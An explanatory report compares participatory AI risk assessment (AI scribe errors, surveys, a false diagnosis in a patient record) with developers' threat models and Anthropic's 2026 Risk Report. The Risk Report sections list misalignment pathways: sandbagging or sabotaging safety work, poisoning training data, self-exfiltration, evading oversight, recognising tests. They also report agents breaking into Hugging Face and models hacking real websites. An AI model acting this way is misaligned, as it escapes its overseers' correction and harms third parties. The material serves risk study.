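# Assessing the risks of deployed AI through affected people and through developers' threat models

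## Two ways to find out what an AI system might do to people

AI risk assessment means finding out how an AI system could hurt people, how likely that is and how bad it would be. Developers do much of this work in advance. They think through the ways a system could cause serious harm, test for them, and add safeguards where the tests reveal problems. Another approach starts with the people who use a deployed system or live with its results, and treats what they notice as evidence. Researchers call an assessment participatory when those people supply evidence or judgements, or share in the decisions.

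### One tool, before and after release

An AI scribe is a program that transcribes a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note. Some scribes also draft referral letters or suggest clinical codes. The doctor should read and correct the draft before it enters the patient's record.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* sets out what a hospital or practice should require from a supplier before using the product. The supplier needs a clinical safety case, a written argument with evidence that the product is safe enough to use, and the hospital keeps its own log of hazards. For example, a note may leave out something critical, or the program may mistake a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis. The program may also cope badly with a regional accent or a speech disorder, and doctors may come to trust the drafts too much.

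*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports one developer's own test of this kind. The developer recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes that GPT-4, now an old model, had written from transcripts of consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinations, meaning that they had no basis in the transcript. The doctors classed 84 of these as major because they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also left out 3.45% of the transcript sentences, though most of these omissions were minor. The team then tested changes to the model's instructions. One revision reduced major omissions from 24 to 10 over 25 notes. Another, which had the model list the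 facts before writing, raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25, and the team dropped it. The great advantage of testing in advance is that the team could reject this version before it was used on any patient.

After release, doctors see things that a set of transcripts may not contain. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners (GPs), including 141 who used scribes. Of these 141, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. The survey also found that 38% saw more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% when the patient had a complex medical history. About half thought the errors were insignificant or minor.

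The survey's figure looks far worse than 1.47%, but the units differ. The notes in the developer's test averaged 29 sentences, so 191 faulty sentences scattered at random would have appeared in about a third of the notes. The doctors in the survey used other products and estimated from memory, so the two figures can be compared only roughly.

Patients are less likely to notice mistakes in the note, because many never read it. KFF Health News, an American health newsroom, advises them to check their visit summaries and tell the clinic about mistakes. Asking patients whether they like the tool doesn't reveal these mistakes. Most respondents to the survey in *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* found the tool helpful and wanted it at future visits, but they were not asked how accurate they thought it was.

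A patient's contribution is clearer in a case involving a related tool, which summarises documents arriving at a GP practice. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. When a nurse went through his file with him, they found a summary by a program called Annie that listed type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. An NHS representative called it a one-off human error, saying that a member of staff had spotted the mistake but got distracted and saved the uncorrected version. The case shows how a bad summary can lead to an unnecessary appointment, partly through an office routine that a test of the model alone would not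 have covered, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

### Risk, harm and the people involved

The EU's AI Act, as quoted in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines risk as the combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses nearly the same formula. For an AI scribe, the probability of harm is roughly the chance that a draft contains a serious error, times the chance that the doctor misses it, times the chance that somebody then acts on it. Asgari and colleagues measured how often drafts contained errors and graded the possible consequences on a scale from inconvenience to several deaths. A test on transcripts cannot show how often a doctor misses an error at the end of a long clinic, and this is also hard to measure with surveys. In *Ambient AI in primary care*,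 16% of GPs said they corrected a tenth or less of their generated documents, which could mean that the drafts were good or that the GPs read them quickly.

From here on, harm means damage or a setback that someone has actually suffered. Much writing on AI also uses the word for possible damage. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, separates harms from hazards, which are possibilities of future harm. It argues that companies can reduce many hazards in their own components without reducing the harm people suffer, because harm often comes from the way components, staff and institutions interact. The London case fits this description well.

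A threat model describes how a system could lead to a given harm, including who or what would cause it, the steps involved, and what could stop it. For example, an AI scribe might record a drug the doctor never prescribed, the doctor might approve the note without reading it, and a colleague might later renew the prescription from the record. The doctor could stop this by reviewing the note, and a pharmacist could stop it by querying the prescription. Developers of the most capable general models write threat models of the same form for much larger harms, such as help with building weapons.

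The developer is the organisation that builds the system or the model inside it. The deployer uses a system that somebody else built, as a hospital does with an AI scribe. EU law uses the term "provider" for what this report calls a developer, and it does not count people who use AI in their private lives as deployers. NIST notes that developers often have no information about how a system may be used, and that deployers may not recognise that their use brings risks the developer never considered.

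Affected people are all those who use a system or bear its consequences. For the scribe, they include both the doctor who uses it and the patient, who may not know it is there. NIST's *Appendix A* also distinguishes end users from affected individuals, who "do not necessarily interact with the deployed system". This matters when collecting evidence, because a feedback button inside the scribe reaches only doctors. The London patient could not have pressed one, because he never used Annie.

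### When, and by whose judgement

When an assessment happens and who judges the risks are separate questions, but people often conflate them by describing the two approaches as "before release" and "after release".

Developers keep looking for problems after they release a product. The AI Act calls this a post-market monitoring system, which covers everything a provider does to collect and review experience from use in order to spot problems that need correcting. British makers of medical devices must by law report serious incidents to the regulator, and NHS England also tells hospitals to collect their own monitoring data, separate from the manufacturer's.

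Outsiders can also assess an AI system before its release. When the Canadian province of Ontario drew up a list of approved AI scribes, its purchasing agency sent every bidder recordings of the same two simulated appointments. The bidders ran the recordings through their own systems, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that nine of the 20 approved products invented information, such as a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings.

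| | Developer or its experts judge | Affected people judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Before release or purchase** | A scribe company lists hazards and measures error rates on transcripts | Clinicians assess the notes of competing scribes; members of the public discuss what an AI product should be allowed to do |
| **After release** | The company reviews performance data and reports serious incidents | GPs say how often they find errors; a patient reports a false entry in his record |

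Assessments do not always fit into one cell. Asgari and colleagues worked at Tortus AI, the London company whose prompts they were testing, but the labels came from doctors, whose profession uses scribes. The Ontario evaluators were also medical professionals, but they came from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, two health organisations that the purchasing agency had consulted, and the audit mentions no patients among them. A pilot study, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, is easier to classify. In it, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 real notes over two months in 2024. They rated 356 of the notes for invented content, omissions, wrong inclusions and bias, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do. The physicians were users judging a system in service, although the project had designed the form they used.

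### How much say people get

People can participate to different degrees, and much of the disagreement about participation is over which degree counts. At the lowest degree, they supply information, as when a patient tells the clinic that his record lists a disease he does not have. A physician who scores how dangerous an error could be participates more, because she gives a judgement. People participate more still when they share in decisions, such as what error rate is too high or whether the clinic keeps the scribe.

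Ontario shows that people can evaluate a product and still have little influence over whether it is approved. The doctors' comments were specific and alarming, but the scoring rules gave them little weight. The accuracy of the notes made up 4% of a bidder's maximum score, while a business presence in the province made up 30%. Accuracy had no pass mark, so a product could score zero on it and still win approval.

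Some critics consider anything short of shared decision-making inadequate. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), commenting on a draft of NIST's risk framework, objected to giving affected communities a "consultative" role and asked that they be "key decision-makers". *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) traces this argument to Sherry Arnstein, who pictured participation as a ladder from extractive to empowering and called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". The paper also uses the term "participation-washing" for projects that use people's input to reach a conclusion already chosen. It does not count people as participants if a company harvests their data without their knowledge.

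The lower degrees can still be worth having. The London patient uncovered a false diagnosis without a seat on a committee. But he had no assurance that anyone would change the tool as a result, which depends on who holds the report and what they must do with it.

Who takes part in an assessment matters as much as how much say they get. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, argues for starting with the people a system is most likely to hurt, and is wary of the large public forums that Meta has run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Those forums asked thousands of participants from around the world, among other things, whether people should have romantic relationships with chatbots. Young acknowledges their scale but objects that they tend to produce abstract opinions and may dilute the concerns of those with most at stake. A random sample of the public has a better claim to speak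 for everyone, so the choice depends on whether an assessor wants a public mandate or a list of the system's faults.

### Where the two approaches came from

Threat modelling comes from computer security, where engineers ask who might attack a system, by what route, and which defence would stop them. This security practice is still in use. Ontario required AI scribe vendors to submit threat risk assessments, which look for security weaknesses before an IT system goes live or changes significantly, but five of the 20 approved vendors submitted none. AI developers have had to stretch the method to cover accidents, such as a scribe making up a diagnosis, because these don't involve the intruder that a security engineer can usually assume.

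Participatory methods have several origins. Birhane and colleagues follow the usual account, which starts with Scandinavian researchers of the 1970s and 80s who wanted workers to have more control over their jobs and helped unions negotiate over new technology. In the same decades, American companies adopted participatory design to make better office products at lower cost. Consumers benefited somewhat, but participants gained little power. Young adds two other traditions: community research in fields such as education and social work, which tries to move decisions towards the people affected, and the citizens' assembly, which comes from political philosophy. These different origins help explain why two projects that both claim to be participatory can have little in common.

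The practice of collecting reports from individuals and reading them together comes mainly from aviation and medicine. American pilots have sent confidential safety reports to a system run by NASA since 1976, and British doctors have reported suspected side effects of medicines on "Yellow Cards" since 1964. The Yellow Card scheme now also takes concerns about medical devices, and NHS England encourages hospitals to use it when an AI scribe that counts as a medical device goes wrong.

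### Public collections of incidents and risks

The AI Incident Database, one of three public collections that appear throughout research on AI harm, indexes harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and the database groups reports of the same event under one numbered incident. The numbers had reached 1,697 by September 2026, though the highest number is not exactly the total number of incidents. Entries can also be added late. A Kansas police officer was arrested in October 2022 for tracking his wife with licence-plate readers, and the database did not include the story until almost four years later.

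The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that draws on news coverage. AI writes the summaries, and each entry gives a reason for classing the event as an incident or a hazard. *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026) is the entry on the Ontario audit. *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026) records complaints by clinicians at Kaiser Permanente in California that their scribe often gets notes wrong. An error that a doctor quietly corrects would not normally make the news, so it would not reach the monitor.

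The MIT AI Risk Repository, by contrast, mainly collects kinds of risk. Its researchers extracted 777 risks from 43 published taxonomies (lists of risks sorted into categories) for the first release in 2024 and have enlarged it since. The same project runs a tracker that uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and rate each incident's severity under 13 types of harm. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample to some degree, and that patterns in the data need checking by other means. The tracker also rates incidents one at a time, so it leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

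## How developers build and use threat models

Developers of the most capable models rely on threat models to prevent harms that have not yet happened and so do not appear in incident databases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that have published a policy for this work since a 2024 summit in Seoul. Anthropic calls its policy a responsible scaling policy, OpenAI a preparedness framework and Google DeepMind a frontier safety framework.

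These safety frameworks were voluntary at first, but lawmakers now rely on them. A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it, though it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

### From a feared outcome to a decision

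A complete threat modeling exercise has seven steps, though companies differ in the details. Fraud is a safe example to work through. In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer is about to release a chatbot that can hold long, natural conversations.

The developer first chooses which outcomes to prevent. It draws on past crimes, the law and the opinions of specialists to write a short list that states how bad an outcome must be to count. The team can test for an outcome as specific as "a gang uses the model to take the savings of thousands of people by posing as their relatives", but "fraud" would be too vague.

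The team then writes down the pathways to each outcome, including who would carry them out and every step they would need to complete. In this example, the gang buys a list of phone numbers, messages them, talks for days with anyone who answers, persuades the victim to transfer money, and moves the money through other people's accounts before a bank can freeze it. The same gang might instead send false invoices to companies, which is a separate pathway with different steps. People who have investigated fraud are useful at this stage, because the team will not assess a pathway that nobody has written down.

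After writing down the pathways, the developer looks for the step where its model makes a difference. The gang can already buy phone numbers, and a chatbot won't find people willing to lend the gang their bank accounts. The gang is limited by labour, since one swindler can keep up only so many conversations. Researchers call the difference a model makes "uplift". Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) defines this as how much more harm people cause with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. The uplift in the fraud case is mostly in scale. This step gives the developer a testable claim about a bottleneck.

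The developer can now set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it says stronger safeguards are needed. For the gang, the threshold might be that one person with the model can hold as many convincing conversations as fifty people without it. Stelling and colleagues recommend a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the purposes of Anthropic's policy, describes the hope that such policies would push developers to tie abilities to threat models in this way. Many people were already interested in testing for dangerous abilities, but a test score means little until someone can say what harm the ability would lead to.

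Next, the developer could test the model by recruiting volunteers to play the targets and comparing operators who have the model with operators who don't. It should switch off the model's refusals first, because a determined criminal may find a way round them. The comparison gives an estimate of uplift, which can easily be too low. The testers may be worse than real criminals at getting the most from the model, or the model may underperform on purpose (sandbagging).

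If the model reaches the threshold, the developer chooses safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, limiting what new accounts can do, or looking for many near-identical conversations from one customer. Stelling and colleagues want companies to decide in advance that if the measured risk reaches a stated level, the safeguards must reach a matching level. If they can't, the company should pause development or release until they can.

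The last step is to judge the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose a gang working by hand reaches 2,000 people a month, 1% of them pay, and each victim loses $3,000, so the gang takes $60,000. With the model, it reaches 100,000 people and takes $3 million. If the safeguards stop 95% of the conversations, the gang still reaches 5,000 people and takes $150,000, two and a half times what it took without the model. The safeguards would have to stop 98% to bring the losses back to $60,000.

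Somebody must then decide whether it is acceptable for each gang to take an extra $90,000 a month, given everything else the model is good for. The estimate alone isn't enough to decide this, and it depends on numbers the developer can't easily find out. A test with volunteers may give a fair idea of how many conversations one operator can manage, but information about the share of people who pay, and how the loss affects them, has to come from outside the company.

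### Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains four capability thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and another covers novel chemical or biological weapons. A third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could use their position for sabotage. The fourth covers the automation of research, especially AI research.

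The automation threshold shows how precise a threshold can be. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, a gain of 81 times.

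Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that applies the chain to its current models. Each report must describe the threat models, test results, safeguards and remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and describes the situation as of July 15. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an unreleased model that is slightly more capable overall and that only Anthropic's staff use.

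The report groups the dangers into three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It treats misalignment the most formally. Broadly, a model is misaligned when it computes something that a reasonable person with full understanding would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic trained it on, and this could affect its output. The concern is that a model with wide access inside an organisation could use it to make a later catastrophe more likely.

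*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a walk-through on the forum LessWrong, lists the eight pathways Anthropic considers. A model could hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it. It could plant hidden flaws in code or poison training data to help a future misaligned model. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed inside the company. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

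Anthropic splits the total risk into harm through these eight pathways, harm through pathways not on the list, and harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose. For the listed pathways it considers misalignment that it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across a wide range of inputs, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. The risk from each is a product of three terms:

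*risk = probability that the misalignment exists × harm it would then do × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent*

The walk-through collects Anthropic's judgement of each term:

| Misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across many inputs | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
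| Unknown, in particular contexts | Low (combined with harm) | Low (combined with probability) | Low |

This is the same kind of calculation as the one for the fraudsters, but with words instead of numbers. Most of the judgements depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. The absence of serious misbehaviour in the records is good evidence that there isn't any if the models can't hide it well, but much weaker evidence if they can. Anthropic accepts that if this claim failed, several of its other claims would too.

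The report also claims that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that little risk lies outside the eight pathways. According to the walk-through, Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could play out, and these were the possibilities it found. For each one, it argues that the pathway is unlikely or that the company would catch the problem before it did harm. The walk-through calls this unsatisfying, and the argument does amount to saying that a careful search found nothing else.

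Anthropic lists four limitations, all of them ways in which the evidence for a low rating could mislead. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. They might also recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and so behave better in them than in real use. Finally, misalignment tied to particular contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

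Anthropic raised its official rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Seven weeks earlier, in June, it had corrected the system card for Mythos 5, the document that accompanies a new model, because the summary gave the risk as "low" while the full text gave it as "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the core argument, in which Anthropic concludes that its claims still imply a very low risk through the listed pathways. Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. One reason was that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to the post, the break-in made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment would be easy to spot.

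So the higher rating mainly reflects a loss of confidence. Mowshowitz agrees with the change but points out that the old label was too low, because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone as "low" and the total risk can't be lower than that.

The rating for known kinds of weapons also got worse after Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its filters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the size of the gap in its title. The earlier rating had lowered the estimated danger to account for a safeguard that was partly switched off, and testing the model could not have revealed this error.

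Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but on weaker evidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in the models. The independent evaluator METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's risk report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but thinks the models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

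### How the frameworks score

Companies disagree about which outcomes belong in the first step. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. OpenAI treats them as grounds for holding a model back. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A model could therefore be delayed at OpenAI for an ability that has no threshold of its own at Anthropic.

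Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, compared all twelve frameworks in December 2025. They scored each one against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported every score with reasons and quotations. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%.

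Risk modelling, which traces how a danger turns into harm, belongs to the part on identifying risks. The median score for that part was 16%, the lowest of the four, and even the best practices combined reached only 47%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they did not already know about. They start from a fixed list of risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and have no stated process for adding to it.

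Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to anything measurable. The assessors point out that a company's choice of safeguards implies a tolerance even if the company never states one. But when the tolerance is unstated, people who might bear the risk have no figure to object to. There is also a separate dispute about who should set that figure.

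The low scores may differ from what companies do in practice, because the assessors graded written commitments. They also gave credit for having a commitment without judging its quality. One assessor, Siméon Campos, led the work on the framework that supplied the criteria. Anthropic's 34% applies to an earlier version of its policy, which it has since rewritten. Strict grading still can't easily explain the near-zero scores on unknown risks, which mean that the companies' frameworks contained almost nothing to grade.

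### The case for working in advance

Aviation became safer by learning from accidents, and AI incident databases apply the same idea. This works when each accident is small enough for people to investigate and fix the cause. Stelling and colleagues argue that it may not work for some harms from AI, because they could be global or irreversible. Examples include an engineered pandemic and loss of control of an AI system. Reports from affected people would come too late for harms that must not happen even once, so developers have to reason about what could happen, however uncertain that reasoning is.

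Developers can also use knowledge that nobody else has. Members of the public could not have reported a fault in Model 2, because they had no access to it. Anthropic's staff could test it without its usual safeguards and compare it with earlier models whose training they understood. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Anthropic produced its first report of this kind, on Claude Opus 4. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, which an outside panel could hardly have gathered. Studying a real deployment revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

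The timing gives a developer choices it later loses. OpenAI could slow down Astra when doing so meant only a delay. After a release, customers build products on a model, and if someone steals the model itself, the developer cannot take it back.

When a company writes down its case as numbered claims, critics can also say exactly which ones they dispute. Mowshowitz could accept that models probably lack strong covert capabilities and still reject the claim that the eight pathways are enough. He started out sceptical of Risk Reports and now thinks they reveal a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming.

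### Pathways nobody imagined

A threat model can only cover the risks its writers think of. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then prepared an answer to each. Success on those eight would predict success on a ninth only if the company had not known the eight in advance. He thinks that ruling out the listed pathways does not rule out everything else, though he doesn't think the list is bad.

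Events have given this some support. The misalignment threat model covers intentional harm and excludes honest mistakes, but in Mowshowitz's reading, most of the damage in the events around the Hugging Face break-in was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also objects that the argument in Anthropic's February report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. The July policy covers this case, since acceleration alone can cross the threshold.

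Anthropic's best reply is that its argument doesn't rest only on its list of pathways. If models are bad at hiding what they do, its staff have a fair chance of noticing trouble even on a pathway they never listed. Mowshowitz accepts that this would help in many areas. But he points to some 141,000 test runs in which Claude models had internet access that Anthropic had not intended. In three cases they hacked real websites, and Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case that the first search missed. The models had been told that they were in a simulation. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, which is reassuring about how often such incidents happen but less so about how quickly Anthropic would notice them.

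### Harms outside the chosen domains

Anthropic's four thresholds do not cover a false diagnosis in a patient's record or job losses. They would cover the fraud in the worked example only if it grew large enough to destabilise global systems, which is roughly what Anthropic means by catastrophic. The August report's section on automated research covers shifts of power between nations and humans losing control, but not the effects on people whose work the models take over.

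Anthropic replies that the policy is meant to focus on the worst outcomes. It handles other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. This division is sensible as long as nobody mistakes a "low" rating for a judgement on the whole product. A hospital choosing a model for its AI scribe, for example, would learn almost nothing from that rating.

### The company's interest in the answer

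Developers make money from the systems they assess. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer give final approval to each Risk Report and decide whether development can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, usually learn of the decision afterwards. A commenter on the LessWrong walk-through quotes a passage from the August report in which Anthropic says it is "strongly incentivized" to have its models replace as much of its technical staff's work as possible. Fully replacing that work is one way to cross Anthropic's automation threshold.

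This interest could do the most damage in the wording of thresholds, because a company can change a threshold after its models approach it. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to be AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and is now AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The change may have good technical reasons, since the old phrase was vague. Mowshowitz thinks it is reasonable to prioritise the new scenario, but worries about considering only that one. He would like companies to honour a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless, because it was set in advance to bind them.

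Anthropic also explains why it no longer promises to reduce its own risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals do. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would determine the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. When a decision to proceed relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, the board and the trust must explicitly approve it. Several companies use this reasoning, and Stelling and colleagues warn that if each measures itself against the others, all of them could lower their standards together.

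Anthropic has been open about the risk in other ways. It warned prospective shareholders that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, as Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports. It also raised its own risk rating and disclosed embarrassing failures in the months before it went public. These disclosures don't prove that its judgements are sound, but they suggest that it wasn't only looking for a comfortable answer when it wrote its report.

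### What outsiders can check

A developer's assessment draws on knowledge that outsiders lack, which makes it valuable but hard to verify. Readers of the public version see the conclusions but not all of the evidence. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic explained that it had removed text that might help people misuse its models, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. The first reason is hard to dispute, but the second requires the company to weigh its own interest in secrecy against the public's interest in the information.

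Anthropic lets selected people read more than it publishes. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and staff can report violations of the policy anonymously. The company also gave METR all the text it had redacted from its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

The terms of outside review have varied since. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much wider access for the review of automated research that followed in November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing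 material mattered to the findings.

Most of this depends on Anthropic's consent. The policy guarantees a full external review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the automation threshold, and Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review at any time, but it had not requested a review of the August report when the report came out.

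## Surveys, workshops and audits by users

Outside reviewers need a developer's consent to see the evidence behind its risk ratings, but anyone can ask the public what might go wrong with AI. Researchers have surveyed large samples, asked people to judge short scenarios, and had them try to make real systems fail. In each case an organiser chooses the participants and sets the task, whereas the London patient found a false diagnosis in his file without being asked to test anything.

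Asking outsiders is one way to look for the unknown risks that most safety frameworks neglect, provided the outsiders know something the developer doesn't.

### Asking a sample of the public

*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It aimed for equal numbers from ten groups, made by combining five ethnic categories with two age bands. The survey introduced "Tech-X", an invented technology much like ChatGPT, and "Tech-X 10", an imagined successor five to ten years later. Participants listed tasks for both and picked the one they thought AI would change most. They described how this use could hurt people if somebody misused it and if it worked badly, named the groups that would suffer most, and rated the size of the harm. They then described what people would lose and gain if nobody ever built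 the application, and finally said whether anyone should build it.

To sort and count the written answers, three researchers read those from about 80 people and agreed on a set of labels. GPT-4 then applied the labels to the rest. Its labels matched the researchers' moderately to substantially on the answers that both had labelled.

When asked about misuse, 35% of participants described social or psychological harm, such as manipulation, misinformation or damage to mental health, and 33% described economic harm. When asked about poor performance, 34% described economic harm and 30% physical harm. About 5% mentioned a loss of trust in institutions such as medicine. After describing these harms, 83% still said someone should develop the application they had picked. The best predictor of this answer was how badly they thought people would suffer without the application, which a survey asking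 only about harms would not have measured.

The team published the answers for other researchers to use. Tech-X doesn't exist, so no developer had to respond.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an exercise that the American non-profit ran in June 2023. OpenAI had agreed beforehand to consider the results and respond to them, and it did respond. The project recruited 1,000 people who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants repeatedly chose between two statements about what it would take to make AI safe for the public, and they could also add their own. Software then ranked all 136 statements by their wins and losses. Staff had written 92 of them and participants 44, but the top five all came from participants.

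The organisers had hoped for a list of risks that developers could build tests for, but on average voters preferred statements about oversight, understanding and governance to those about any type of risk. A proposal to get rid of regulations came last. The winning statement was about relying too much on something people don't understand. Six participants later discussed the results with OpenAI. One of them, who used ChatGPT every day, compared it to GPS, which had stopped people memorising their surroundings, and said she could see herself "falling into that same trap".

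The project made six recommendations, including tests for over-reliance and careful monitoring after release. OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation and pointed to work already under way. It did not commit to a particular test or date, and the participants had no say in what it did next.

A ranking can also hide how little people agree. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) draws on 234 imagined scenarios of harm. Six or seven lay people had rated each scenario for severity, magnitude and plausibility. Their agreement averaged 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would give. With so few raters and so little agreement, different raters could easily have produced a different ranking.

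### From a scenario to a list of harms

A developer who learns that the public fears "economic harm" still doesn't know which part of the system to fix. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) tries to solve this problem by starting from five kinds of bias that enter a system while people build, test or deploy it. For example, evaluation bias arises when the test data don't represent the people the system will serve, and deployment bias arises when someone uses the system for a job it wasn't designed to do.

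The method starts with a field, and the researchers tried disease diagnosis and hiring. They used GPT-4 to suggest people and organisations with a stake in each, then cut the list to four. For diagnosis, these were the patient, marginalised groups of patients, the developer and the healthcare institution.

ChatGPT then drafted a short scenario for each kind of bias. In one, a dental program looks for tooth decay in X-rays. Its developers tested it only in city clinics with advanced equipment, so it misses cavities in images from the older machines at community health centres. The scenario ends with a question about which harms readers would face in a given role, such as the patient's.

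Readers could tick up to two harms from a fixed list, which included lost opportunities, extra work, alienation and worse health. The method calls for crowd workers, but this trial used 251 students, mostly in computer science, at two European universities. After an hour's lecture on bias and harm, each student judged two scenarios. ChatGPT answered the same questions for every scenario, and the team pooled its answers with the students'.

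A harm stays on the list if at least half of the answers include it. In the dental case, 18 answers concerned the patient. Ten included worse health, ten a lost opportunity and nine the loss of a service, so all three stayed. Economic loss was dropped because only four answers included it. If no harm reaches half, the most frequently chosen one stays, along with any others within about five percentage points of it.

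The remaining harms go into a grid with stakeholders as rows and biases as columns. Worse health ranked first or tied for first for patients under all five biases, and lost opportunity was listed for job applicants under all five. These results are plausible, but a developer could probably have guessed them.

There is only thin evidence that particular biases lead people to expect particular harms, which would be more useful to know because it would tell a developer which design choice to examine. The team tested whether answers differed between biases for eight combinations of field and stakeholder, and found strong evidence of a difference for only one, marginalised groups of patients (p = 0.001). Four more passed only because the team used a loose threshold of 0.10. Each scenario had about 16 answers, so one student could change a percentage by about six points.

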